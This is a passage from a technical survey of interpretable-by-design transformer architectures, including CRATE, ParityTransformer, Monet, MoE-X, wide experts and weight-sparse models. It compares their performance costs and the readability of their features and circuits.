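Language models of this kind have remained small. The largest appears to be a 182-million-parameter model in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which keeps CRATE's attention and removes the MLP. The paper treats each token as a signal in one subspace plus noise from the others, and proves that every layer improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a constant factor. The proof assumes idealised data and an attention function that discards weak matches, but the trained models use an ordinary softmax.

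| Model | Parameters | Loss on Wikipedia text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, shared grid | 102M | 4.65 | 25% |
| Attention only, shared grid | 182M | 4.22 | 29% |
| Attention only, separate grids | 122M | 4.19 | 38% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 4.13 | 40% |

With separate query, key and value grids, the attention-only model nearly matched GPT-2. With the shared grid, even a model almost 50% larger than GPT-2 did worse on Wikipedia text and much worse on LAMBADA, though it beat GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank, with a loss of 5.08 against 5.75. On balance, the results suggest that the shared grid, which comes directly from the derivation, hurts performance more than removing the MLP does. Wang and colleagues don't score the readability of their language models, so their results give little evidence of how much readability the shared grid adds.

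### The cost in common units

The size multiplier for the first CRATE model is based on an estimate of how many parameters a GPT-2 model would need to reach a loss of 3.37. The line through the two GPT-2 models gives about 20 million, and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give about 27 million.

| Model | Loss gap at equal size (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CRATE, 60M | 0.31 (rough estimate) | 0.3 to 0.45 (converted) | no estimate |
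| CRATE with wide dictionary, 81M | no estimate | no estimate | above 1.3 |
| Attention only, shared grid, 182M | above 0.09 on Wikipedia text | below 0.7 on Wikipedia text | no estimate |

The compute figure is a lower bound because the 12-layer CRATE used at least 1.3 times as much computation as GPT-2 on the same amount of text and still had a higher loss. The penalties may partly reflect a lack of tuning. The first, shorter paper on CRATE, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), says that it used the simplest design choices available and didn't try to compete with heavily engineered transformers. Comparing parameter counts could instead understate the penalties, since CRATE reuses its parameters and a small model can still need a lot of computation.

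## Sparse hidden features and many small experts

CRATE's objective rewards sparse activations, yet its neurons were active more often than GPT-2's. A stricter design allows only a fixed number of active features at each layer. The model represents each token with a few features from a large set, as a sparse autoencoder does, and must then compute with that representation. A related approach builds on mixture-of-experts models.

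### Why a learned dictionary is expensive

A layer of this kind needs a dictionary with one direction for every feature, and it needs far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of about 33,000 features or more. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, a learned dictionary of 32,768 features needs 67 million parameters to detect the features and another 67 million to write them back. Over 24 layers, that adds 3.2 billion parameters to a model that otherwise has 1.3 billion.

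It is also slow. A graphics chip must copy weights from its main memory before using them, and this is efficient only if many tokens share each copy. Readable features tend to be active on few tokens, and some may be active on only one in a whole batch. Codebook features, an earlier design with a learned dictionary, had this problem, and Gao and colleagues note that the design's results come from relatively small models.

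### Computing the directions instead of storing them

The ParityTransformer, by Mack and colleagues, calculates most feature directions from the features' numbers when needed, instead of learning or storing them. Mack and colleagues assume any set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because the rest of the network can learn to use whichever directions it is given.

The calculation writes the feature's number in binary. Each coordinate of the direction has its own fixed selection of bits. If the selected bits contain an even number of ones, the coordinate is positive, and otherwise it is negative. This even-or-odd property is called parity. A small example with four coordinates compares feature 13 (1101 in binary) with feature 9 (1001):

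| Coordinate | Bits it counts | Feature 13 | Feature 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, fourth | + (two ones) | + (two ones) |
| 2 | first, second, fourth | − (three ones) | + (two ones) |
| 3 | second, third | − (one) | + (none) |
| 4 | third, fourth | − (one) | − (one) |

The two directions agree on two coordinates and disagree on two, so they are at right angles. The features differ only in the second bit, and their signs differ exactly where a coordinate counts that bit. The selections therefore have to be chosen so that any two features disagree on about half the coordinates. Mack and colleagues do this with an error-correcting code that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. It guarantees that no two directions overlap by more than

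2/√d + 1/d

where d is the number of dimensions and identical directions overlap by 1. For 2,048 dimensions the limit is about 0.04, compared with 0.5 for the three features that shared two neurons. The selections for all features together take up about 6 kilobytes.

Before each MLP, the two-level version of the model does the following:

1. It treats the stream's own coordinates as the first group of features and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values.
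2. Each of those 16 has a fixed set of "children" among 32,768 calculated features. The model scores only these children and keeps the strongest 32.
3. It adds up the 48 chosen directions, each multiplied by its strength, rescales the sum to the length of the original vector and passes it to the MLP.

A three-level version adds 64 active features from a further list of 131,072. In early experiments, up to 90% of features stopped being used during training. Adjusting each feature's score using its running average and spread solved this problem.

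Mack and colleagues compared training speed with that of a standard model and of a model with a learned dictionary in every layer:

| Model | Slowdown, ParityTransformer | Slowdown, learned dictionary | Parameters with learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203M, two levels | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 1.0B |
| 203M, three levels | 2.1 times | 16.4 times | 3.4B |
| 1.3B, two levels | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 4.5B |
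| 1.3B, three levels | 1.5 times | ran out of memory | 14.2B |

### A modest tax of eight to fourteen times

The researchers trained ParityTransformers with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained the standard models only until those models reached about the same loss, so the "modest interpretability tax" they report is the extra training the ParityTransformers needed.

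| | 203M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, ParityTransformer / standard | 3.158 / 3.135 | 2.808 / 2.828 |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer / standard | 20B / 2.13B | 20B / 3.0B |
| Extra tokens | 9.4 times | 6.7 times |
| Extra time per token | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Total | 14 times | 8 times |

The paper gives a range of 8–14 times at 1.3 billion parameters, but in its own measurements the figure is 14 at the small size and 8 at the large one. These figures are much smaller than the 100 to 1,000 times reported for models with mostly zero weights, but they are still large. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a standard model trained on all 20 billion tokens would have a loss roughly 0.5 nats lower at the small size and 0.3 nats lower at the large one.

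The baselines make the fall from 14 to 8 hard to trust. The small standard model stopped at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens, before its learning rate had started to come down. At the large size, the researchers trained two baselines. One also stopped partway through its schedule and needed 6.8 billion tokens, while the other completed a shorter schedule and reached about the same loss with 3.0 billion. If a completed schedule helped the small baseline as much, the ratio for the small ParityTransformer would be about 30 instead of 14.

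The large baseline has the opposite problem. Its 1.3 billion parameters are far too many for 3 billion tokens, and by the same constants a smaller model could reach the same loss with about 40% less computation. Compared with the standard model that needs the least computation to reach the same loss, the interpretable model needs about 15 times as much at the small size and 13 times as much at the large one, even before correcting the small baseline's schedule.

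### Are the parity features readable?

Most of the readability tests used a version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with two extra objectives meant to make its features more distinct. This version performed slightly worse than the one used for the headline performance comparison, with a loss of 2.842 rather than 2.808 and LAMBADA accuracy of 26.4% rather than 31.1%.

Mack and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoder features, to compare its features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on a standard model. Classifiers limited to a few features did slightly better with the parity features, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769 for two kinds of autoencoder. The parity features also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. But they did worse on automatically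 written explanations, the test that comes closest to measuring whether someone can tell what a feature means, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. Positive and negative values of one feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers counted them as two features.

Another test measured how many features one must edit to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after the name of a profession. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on all three tasks. However, this count favours the ParityTransformer, because a single edit there could swap one feature for another. In the autoencoders, an edit could change the strength of only one feature, so a swap took two edits. One task also had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run.

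The features were somewhat better than the autoencoder's for steering the model towards a topic. Their highest average score for the intended topic was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 for the autoencoder, and the text stayed more fluent. Each method used its best setup, which was steering at every layer in the ParityTransformer and at one layer in the standard model.

The strongest argument for the design, regardless of these scores, is that everything an MLP receives has passed through the 48 active features, so nothing else can influence it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. The ParityTransformer guarantees it only for the MLP's input, though. Attention reads the ordinary stream, because placing the bottleneck at attention's input gave similar loss but less readable features, and nothing in the design encourages the MLP's own neurons to be clear.

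A complete list can also miss meanings that features carry only in combination. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post about a model made of tiny experts, gave an example in which one feature alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Training to predict text rewards such codes because they fit more information into the same number of active features. The post's author agreed that this was possible and proposed checking whether pairs of experts occur together in patterns that their separate activity doesn't predict. Mack and colleagues report no such check, and 48 active features allow many combinations.

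### From features to experts

The blocks of neurons in a mixture-of-experts model are called experts. A router, usually a single weight matrix, scores the experts for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the few that score highest, weighted by their scores. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that such a layer is mathematically the same as one very wide MLP in which most neurons are zero. The idle neurons need no computation, and Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to lose its advantage in this case.

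Ordinary mixture-of-experts models do seem to benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from a model's neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers that used only one neuron often did almost as well as those that used many, but in standard models they did much worse.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea furthest, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would be impractical. Park, Ahn and colleagues calculate that PEER, an earlier design, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts, even with one neuron each. A model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token would have to store another 103 billion. Monet instead stores 512 versions of each half of an expert and can combine any first half with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts.

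Park and colleagues trained Monet and standard models at three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for the better of Monet's two versions.

| Parameters, Monet / standard | No examples, Monet / standard | Five examples, Monet / standard |
|---|---|---|
| 850M / 770M | 45.3% / 46.3% | 48.5% / 49.2% |
| 1.4B / 1.3B | 47.8% / 48.4% | 51.0% / 51.8% |
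| 4.1B / 3.8B | 51.1% / 52.0% | 55.0% / 56.7% |

Monet is slightly worse at every size despite having 8–10% more parameters. The models have roughly the same number of total parameters, but not of active ones, though the difference is smaller than usual for a mixture of experts. To run efficiently, Monet computes all its stored halves for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero.

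Its experts can be removed selectively. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts associated with Python lowered the success rate on Python problems by 30.6 percentage points and on other languages by an average of 1.1. The evidence consists of examples that individual experts have a single meaning, such as one expert for US states and another for "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues say they have no quantitative test of this.

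### MoE-X and the chess test

Yang and colleagues ran such a test on models that predict chess moves, all with the same number of active parameters. Chess is useful because the board position is known and can be checked against what a neuron could represent. They measured coverage, which is how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction, which is how well the neurons together reveal the whole position.

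| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet (best version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The neurons in Monet and SoLU were less readable than those in the standard model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's shared halves stop its experts from working independently. The test may also be unfair to Monet because it scores neurons, while the claim made for Monet is that its experts have clear meanings.

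MoE-X, the paper's own design, has eight experts and runs two at a time. It uses ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and its router favors the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. ReLU alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, and the special router added little. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained standard model, so a model with the same active size may not have had the same amount of training.

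On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2, and the larger one had 14.8, compared with 17.2. But this time the active sizes didn't match. MoE-X had 180 million active parameters to GPT-2's 124 million at the small size, and 555 million to 354 million at the large size. An ordinary mixture of experts with the same layout is the better comparison. Its perplexities were 18.4 and 15.4, so MoE-X was 0.06 nats worse at the small size and 0.04 nats better at the large one. In an automated test of explanations, the small MoE-X roughly matched autoencoder features from GPT-2. The larger one did better, but it was compared with features from the smaller GPT-2.

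### One expert for each output coordinate

The newest design in this line, from *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), gives each of 768 experts its own single coordinate of the residual stream to write to. In an ordinary mixture, all the selected experts add to the same coordinates. Every expert in the new design reads the whole stream, and the router selects 38 experts for each token. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues trained two models of each type on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code.

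| Model | Total parameters | Multiplications per token | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 104M | 133M | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Wide experts | 274M | 133M | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 364M | 138M | 2.220 | 0.268 |

To compute the readability score, a language model describes a coordinate from 20 passages that activate it strongly, then judges whether the description fits 20 others. Subtracting the score for a different coordinate's description keeps vague descriptions from scoring well. The wide experts scored higher than autoencoder features from the standard model (0.489), but the difference is within the margin of error. Both sets of passages contain only strong activations, so the score could again miss other meanings among the weak ones.

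The ordinary mixture's low score doesn't contradict *The Expert Strikes Back*, because that paper examined neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues score the coordinates where the experts' outputs mix.

The new design beats the standard model by 0.035 nats. But to equalise computation, the standard model's MLP had only 455 neurons for a stream of 768 dimensions, when a typical MLP is several times wider than the stream. A standard model with better proportions might close the gap. The result also depends on depth and length of training, since the standard model was ahead by 0.07 nats in an earlier, shorter experiment with 10 layers. The wide experts do 0.20 nats worse than the ordinary mixture of experts, far more than the differences of 3% in computation and a third in parameters seem likely to explain.

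### The cost in common units

Expert models have to keep all their experts in memory, because they may use any of them for the next token. The published layout implies that the larger MoE-X has about 1.76 billion parameters, although it uses only 555 million per token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for the GPT-2 model it beats. The ParityTransformer needs no more memory for its weights than a standard model, but it needs far more training. The table gives size multipliers for both memory and training, calculated with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

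| Model | Loss gap (nats) | Size multiplier, total parameters | Size multiplier, active parameters | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer, 203M | 0.5 (converted) | 0.2 (converted) | 0.2 (converted) | 14 by running time |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3B | 0.3 (converted) | 0.1 (converted) | 0.1 (converted) | 8 by running time |
| Monet, 850M to 4.1B | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
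| MoE-X, larger model | −0.15 | 0.55 (converted) | 1.7 (converted) | 0.6 (converted) |
| Wide experts, 274M | −0.035 | 0.43 (converted) | 1.1 (converted) | about 1 (converted) |

The gaps for the ParityTransformer assume equal size and data. The gaps for the last two models are measured against the standard models in their papers, and the negative values mostly reflect the general efficiency of mixtures of experts. For a developer who would use a mixture of experts anyway, the penalty is the gap from an ordinary mixture of experts, which is close to zero for MoE-X and 0.20 nats for the wide experts.

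Monet has matched comparisons at three sizes, and the ParityTransformer and MoE-X at two each. The wide experts have one full comparison and the smaller pilot. None of the four papers fits a scaling law to its readable models, and the largest model among them has 4.1 billion parameters.

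## Transformers with most weights set to zero

The ParityTransformer limits which features reach each MLP, but ordinary dense weights still connect those features to thousands of neurons, so it remains hard to follow what the MLP does with them. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead, by setting nearly every weight to zero.

A short post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, explains that weight sparsity, unlike activation sparsity, guarantees that most features have no direct connection to each other. The researcher says this comes at a "terrible cost" because the models are so expensive to train.

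### How training produces the zeros

The models follow the layout of GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels (a channel is one coordinate of the stream). They learned from Python code that OpenAI's language models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimizer updates every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
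2. In each weight matrix, the training code keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept. The limit on the number of nonzero weights starts high and falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. A quarter of the way through an ordinary run, about half the weights are still nonzero. The sparsest models end with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

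The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at the points where a layer reads from the stream, computes something or writes back. Mild limits on activations improved the tradeoff between loss and readability, but stricter ones worsened it. One part of the model stays dense. It is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the latest token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens. The table's meaning is obvious.

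When most weights must be zero, spreading a concept over several channels of the residual stream uses up more of the few nonzero weights. If ten neurons use the same concept, they need ten connections to read it from a single dedicated channel, but fifty if it is spread over five. The zeros also give the stream's axes a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the axes would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

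### Finding the smallest circuit

In each of the 20 tasks, the model is given some Python code and must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must continue a variable name with .add or +=, depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string. In another, it must choose between reading and writing a file, based on the file's name.

The pruning procedure that measures circuit size removes nodes. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a layer's read from or write to a residual channel. Edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one makes 3 nodes and 2 edges.

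1. Every node gets a number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the node stays fixed at its average activation over the training text, which is known as mean ablation.
2. Training adjusts these numbers, while the model's weights stay the same, to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node that remains.
3. A search then finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a task loss of 0.15.

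The same nodes stay on for every prompt and every token. Gao and colleagues ran 256 prunings for each pairing of model and task to find good settings. They also rescaled the pruned model's final scores, and they aren't sure this step is justified in general.

Activation patching, a common alternative to mean ablation, replaces activations with those from a matching prompt that has the other answer. It misses parts of the circuit that handle what the two prompts have in common. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

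The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only each circuit's nodes at their average values. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a quotation

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The embedding puts opening single quotes on one residual channel and opening double quotes on another, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes.
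2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One produces a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. A later attention head uses the detector to decide which token to attend to, and the type signal as the information to copy. The last token therefore attends to the opening quote and receives its type.
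4. A positive result promotes the closing double quote, and a negative result promotes the single one.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 5 and each of the two words after it a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. If the type signal is +1 for double quotes and −1 for single ones, the last token receives about +0.99 or −0.99. Without the detector, all three tokens would have equal weights and the signal would shrink to 0.33, or to 0.01 in a text of 100 tokens.

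The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so they also take part in other computations. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without data from the task. On ordinary code, one of the circuit's nodes is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and close to zero everywhere else. The researchers picked that node as a good example, and others are less clear.

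### A failure predicted from the circuit

The bracket-counting task allows a harder test because its circuit can be used to predict mistakes that nobody had looked for. In this task, the model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list.

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 gives nearly equal weight to every token, so it computes the average of the detector signal over the whole text. It writes this average to a single channel, as a measure of how deeply nested the list is.
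3. A head in layer 4 compares the measure with a threshold. If the measure is high enough, the model predicts two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much other text there is. The table uses invented numbers, with a signal of 1 for each opening bracket and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
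| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two (wrong) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |

The full, unpruned model made both mistakes. A code comment with unmatched brackets led it to close a flat list with two brackets, and it closed long nested lists with only one. The errors on long lists correlated closely with the strength of the nesting channel. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse models.

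This is much better evidence than a plausible label for a neuron, but the circuit is messier than the one for quotes. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the explanation leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some components that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. They warn this can hide superposition, although their checks suggested it did no harm here. They doubt anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

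The third circuit worked out by hand tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Its channels have 100 edges, and the explanation is only partial.

### Smaller circuits, and where the gains stop

The average 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing one sparse model with one dense model that had about the same loss on ordinary code. The ratio was similar at every level of task performance.

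Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss, while widening the model with a fixed number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A wider model has more places to put the same number of weights, so it can express more, because the positions of the weights, as well as their values, in effect store information. Each neuron also has fewer connections.

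Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in their small models, the circuits for harder tasks include nodes with several roles and concepts spread across several nodes. This may be because a small amount of superposition is useful however sparse the weights are, or because the models are too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders.

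Sparser weights also don't improve every aspect of readability. Many nodes, like the nesting channel, carry information in how active they are. These nodes take more explaining than ones that are either on or off. When the researchers restricted every node in a circuit to two values, models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the restriction better, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. The measurements were noisy, but they suggest that a model with the smallest circuits may not have the simplest features.

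### Can pruning invent a circuit?

The 16-fold figure depends on an intensive search for small circuits, which can find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks about pronouns, but on a third task, about question marks, only two of the three sparse models did.

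Drori then pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real pronoun task, but very few for something the model had no reason to learn.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences that pair a male name with a female one, so a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used the shortcut. The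 runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post saw the opposite pattern in their own experiments, so the choice may matter a lot. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Another comment suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit can't depend on their errors cancelling out.

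Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the bracket circuit, because the failures predicted from it appeared in the unpruned model. No such check supports the average over all 20 tasks, and nobody has repeated the 16-fold comparison with a stricter procedure. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has since trained small models at five levels of weight sparsity to measure how much the sparsity level affects claims about circuits.

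### Reading one weight at a time

One can avoid pruning altogether by asking what a single weight does across all of a model's text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for nonzero weights in MLP layers:

1. They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change.
2. A language model reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that picks out the tokens where the weight should matter.
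3. They restore the weight only where a rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns (the recovery). Then they restore it only where the rule doesn't apply (the inverse).

The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 higher than normal, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 higher, so the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule that applied everywhere would have a perfect recovery while explaining nothing, so rules may cover at most half of all tokens.

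Rules can also fit chance patterns in the text they came from, so the researchers tested each rule again on ten fresh samples. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
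| Pythia-70m (a small standard model) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one does about six times better, but the two models don't have equal loss. A weight in a dense model also tends to have a smaller effect on the loss, and small effects are hard to tell from noise. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects were robustly interpretable.

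Most of the rules are simple. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, which the rules split into groups such as those for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The rules rarely use tokens more than two or three positions away and can't express ideas such as "refers to a person", so the method may miss weights that have a clear role.

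The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching it changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models being explained stayed the same. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which trivially do nothing. The nonzero weights are more relevant to understanding the computation, and about 85% of those in the best model still lack a robust rule.

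### Where the computation goes

Sparse models use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models, and much of it goes to multiplying by zero. Suppose a sparse model has 1 billion weights, of which 1 million are nonzero, and performs like a dense model with 5 million weights. Ordinary software processes all 1 billion, which is 200 times as much work per token as the dense model needs. If the hardware could skip the zeros without any overhead, the sparse model would need less compute than the dense one.

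Current chips can't turn every skipped multiplication into saved time. Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which work on solid blocks of numbers. Its other cores can handle scattered weights, but they manage only about 60 trillion. Skipping 999 multiplications in every 1,000 and doing the remaining one 16 times more slowly would still be about 60 times faster in theory. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that using the slower cores saves time only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. If the time needed is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, that suggests a gain closer to tenfold when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

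Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. The researchers list several sources of waste that they think further work could reduce:

| Source of waste | Possible remedy | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an update for every weight, although few survive | Estimate which weights will survive, or check only now and then | Untested |
| Storing the optimizer's running averages for every weight | Keep only the most important ones | Made training noticeably worse |
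| Starting dense and thinning out slowly | Thin out within the first few steps | Similar final loss in some tests |
| Sorting weights to find the largest | Search for a cut-off value instead | Large speedups |
| Neurons that stop contributing | Restart them with better values | Not yet solved |

Even so, the researchers didn't train with the fast sparse code, because their optimization method still relied on dense calculations and they preferred to keep their software easy to change.

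The researchers expect sparse models to run fewer useful operations per second than dense ones, even on specialised hardware, and they consider this limit fundamental. Chips are fast at dense multiplication because they move numbers in large regular blocks, and most of that movement is wasted when a block is nearly all zeros. Hardware built for scattered weights would have to route each one separately, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. This argument applies to zeros in arbitrary positions, and by itself it doesn't rule out a sparse model that needs far fewer operations. The researchers nevertheless conclude that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They are more hopeful about combining weight sparsity with mixtures of experts, which skip whole blocks.

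### Cheaper sparse training in 2026

Engineers want sparse models for other reasons, mainly memory and speed, and some of their recent work addresses the problems in the table. The method in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores updates and running averages only for the weights currently in use, and periodically replaces some of those weights with others.

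Earlier methods of this kind suffered sudden jumps in loss after each change. Xiao and colleagues traced the jumps to the new weights, which have no history in the optimizer. With the usual settings, their first update is too large by a factor of about

(1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2

relative to the intended learning rate. Giving new weights a gradual start removes the jumps. But in the main experiments, a quarter of the weights stay nonzero, about 250 times the share in the sparsest OpenAI models, and the paper doesn't test whether the result is any easier to read.

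*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, fits a scaling law to 500 training runs with up to 93.75% of weights set to zero. The law predicts that, when training repeatedly on 1.3 billion tokens of text, a model with about 60% zeros can match the best possible dense model with an eighth of the computation, counting only nonzero weights. If the hardware processes the zeros too, the sparse model still needs only about a third of the computation. The comparison somewhat favors sparsity, because the best dense model has trained on the same text so many times that further training barely helps it.

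These results are consistent with the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead because these models are much less sparse. In a stream of 2,048 channels, a neuron with 60% of its weights set to zero still reads from about 820 channels. If only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, it reads from about two, or a few more where training enforces a minimum. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss stops improving at high sparsity when training text is limited, so the most efficient models and the most readable ones may differ greatly in sparsity.

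Software for irregular zeros has so far recovered little of the lost speed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that purpose-built GPU code made models run up to 30% faster and train up to 24% faster. Those models get their zeros from a penalty during training instead of a fixed limit, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they are far below a factor of 100.

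Starting from an already trained dense model can also reduce the amount of training needed. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each weight matrix in GPT-2's layers with the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the remaining values. Their model, with 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached a loss of 3.44 using 20.6 million tokens, while a model trained sparsely from scratch reached 3.45 using 2.9 billion.

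That doesn't count the original training of GPT-2. Both models also had only about 68% fewer nonzero weights than the dense layers they replaced, so the experiment doesn't show that the shortcut works when only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were of similar quality. On the other two, removing the from-scratch model's circuits barely affected its answers or improved them, so the procedure hadn't found the parts that its answers depended on.

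### The cost in common units

The size multiplier in the first row counts all weights, including zeros, and assumes that both models train on the same amount of text. The second row comes from Wu and colleagues' formula for 1.3 billion tokens of repeated text, and nobody has shown that such models are readable.

| Model | Loss gap at equal size (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
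| Highly weight-sparse, as few as 1 in 1,000 nonzero | no estimate | 0.001 to 0.01 (converted) | 100 to 1,000 |
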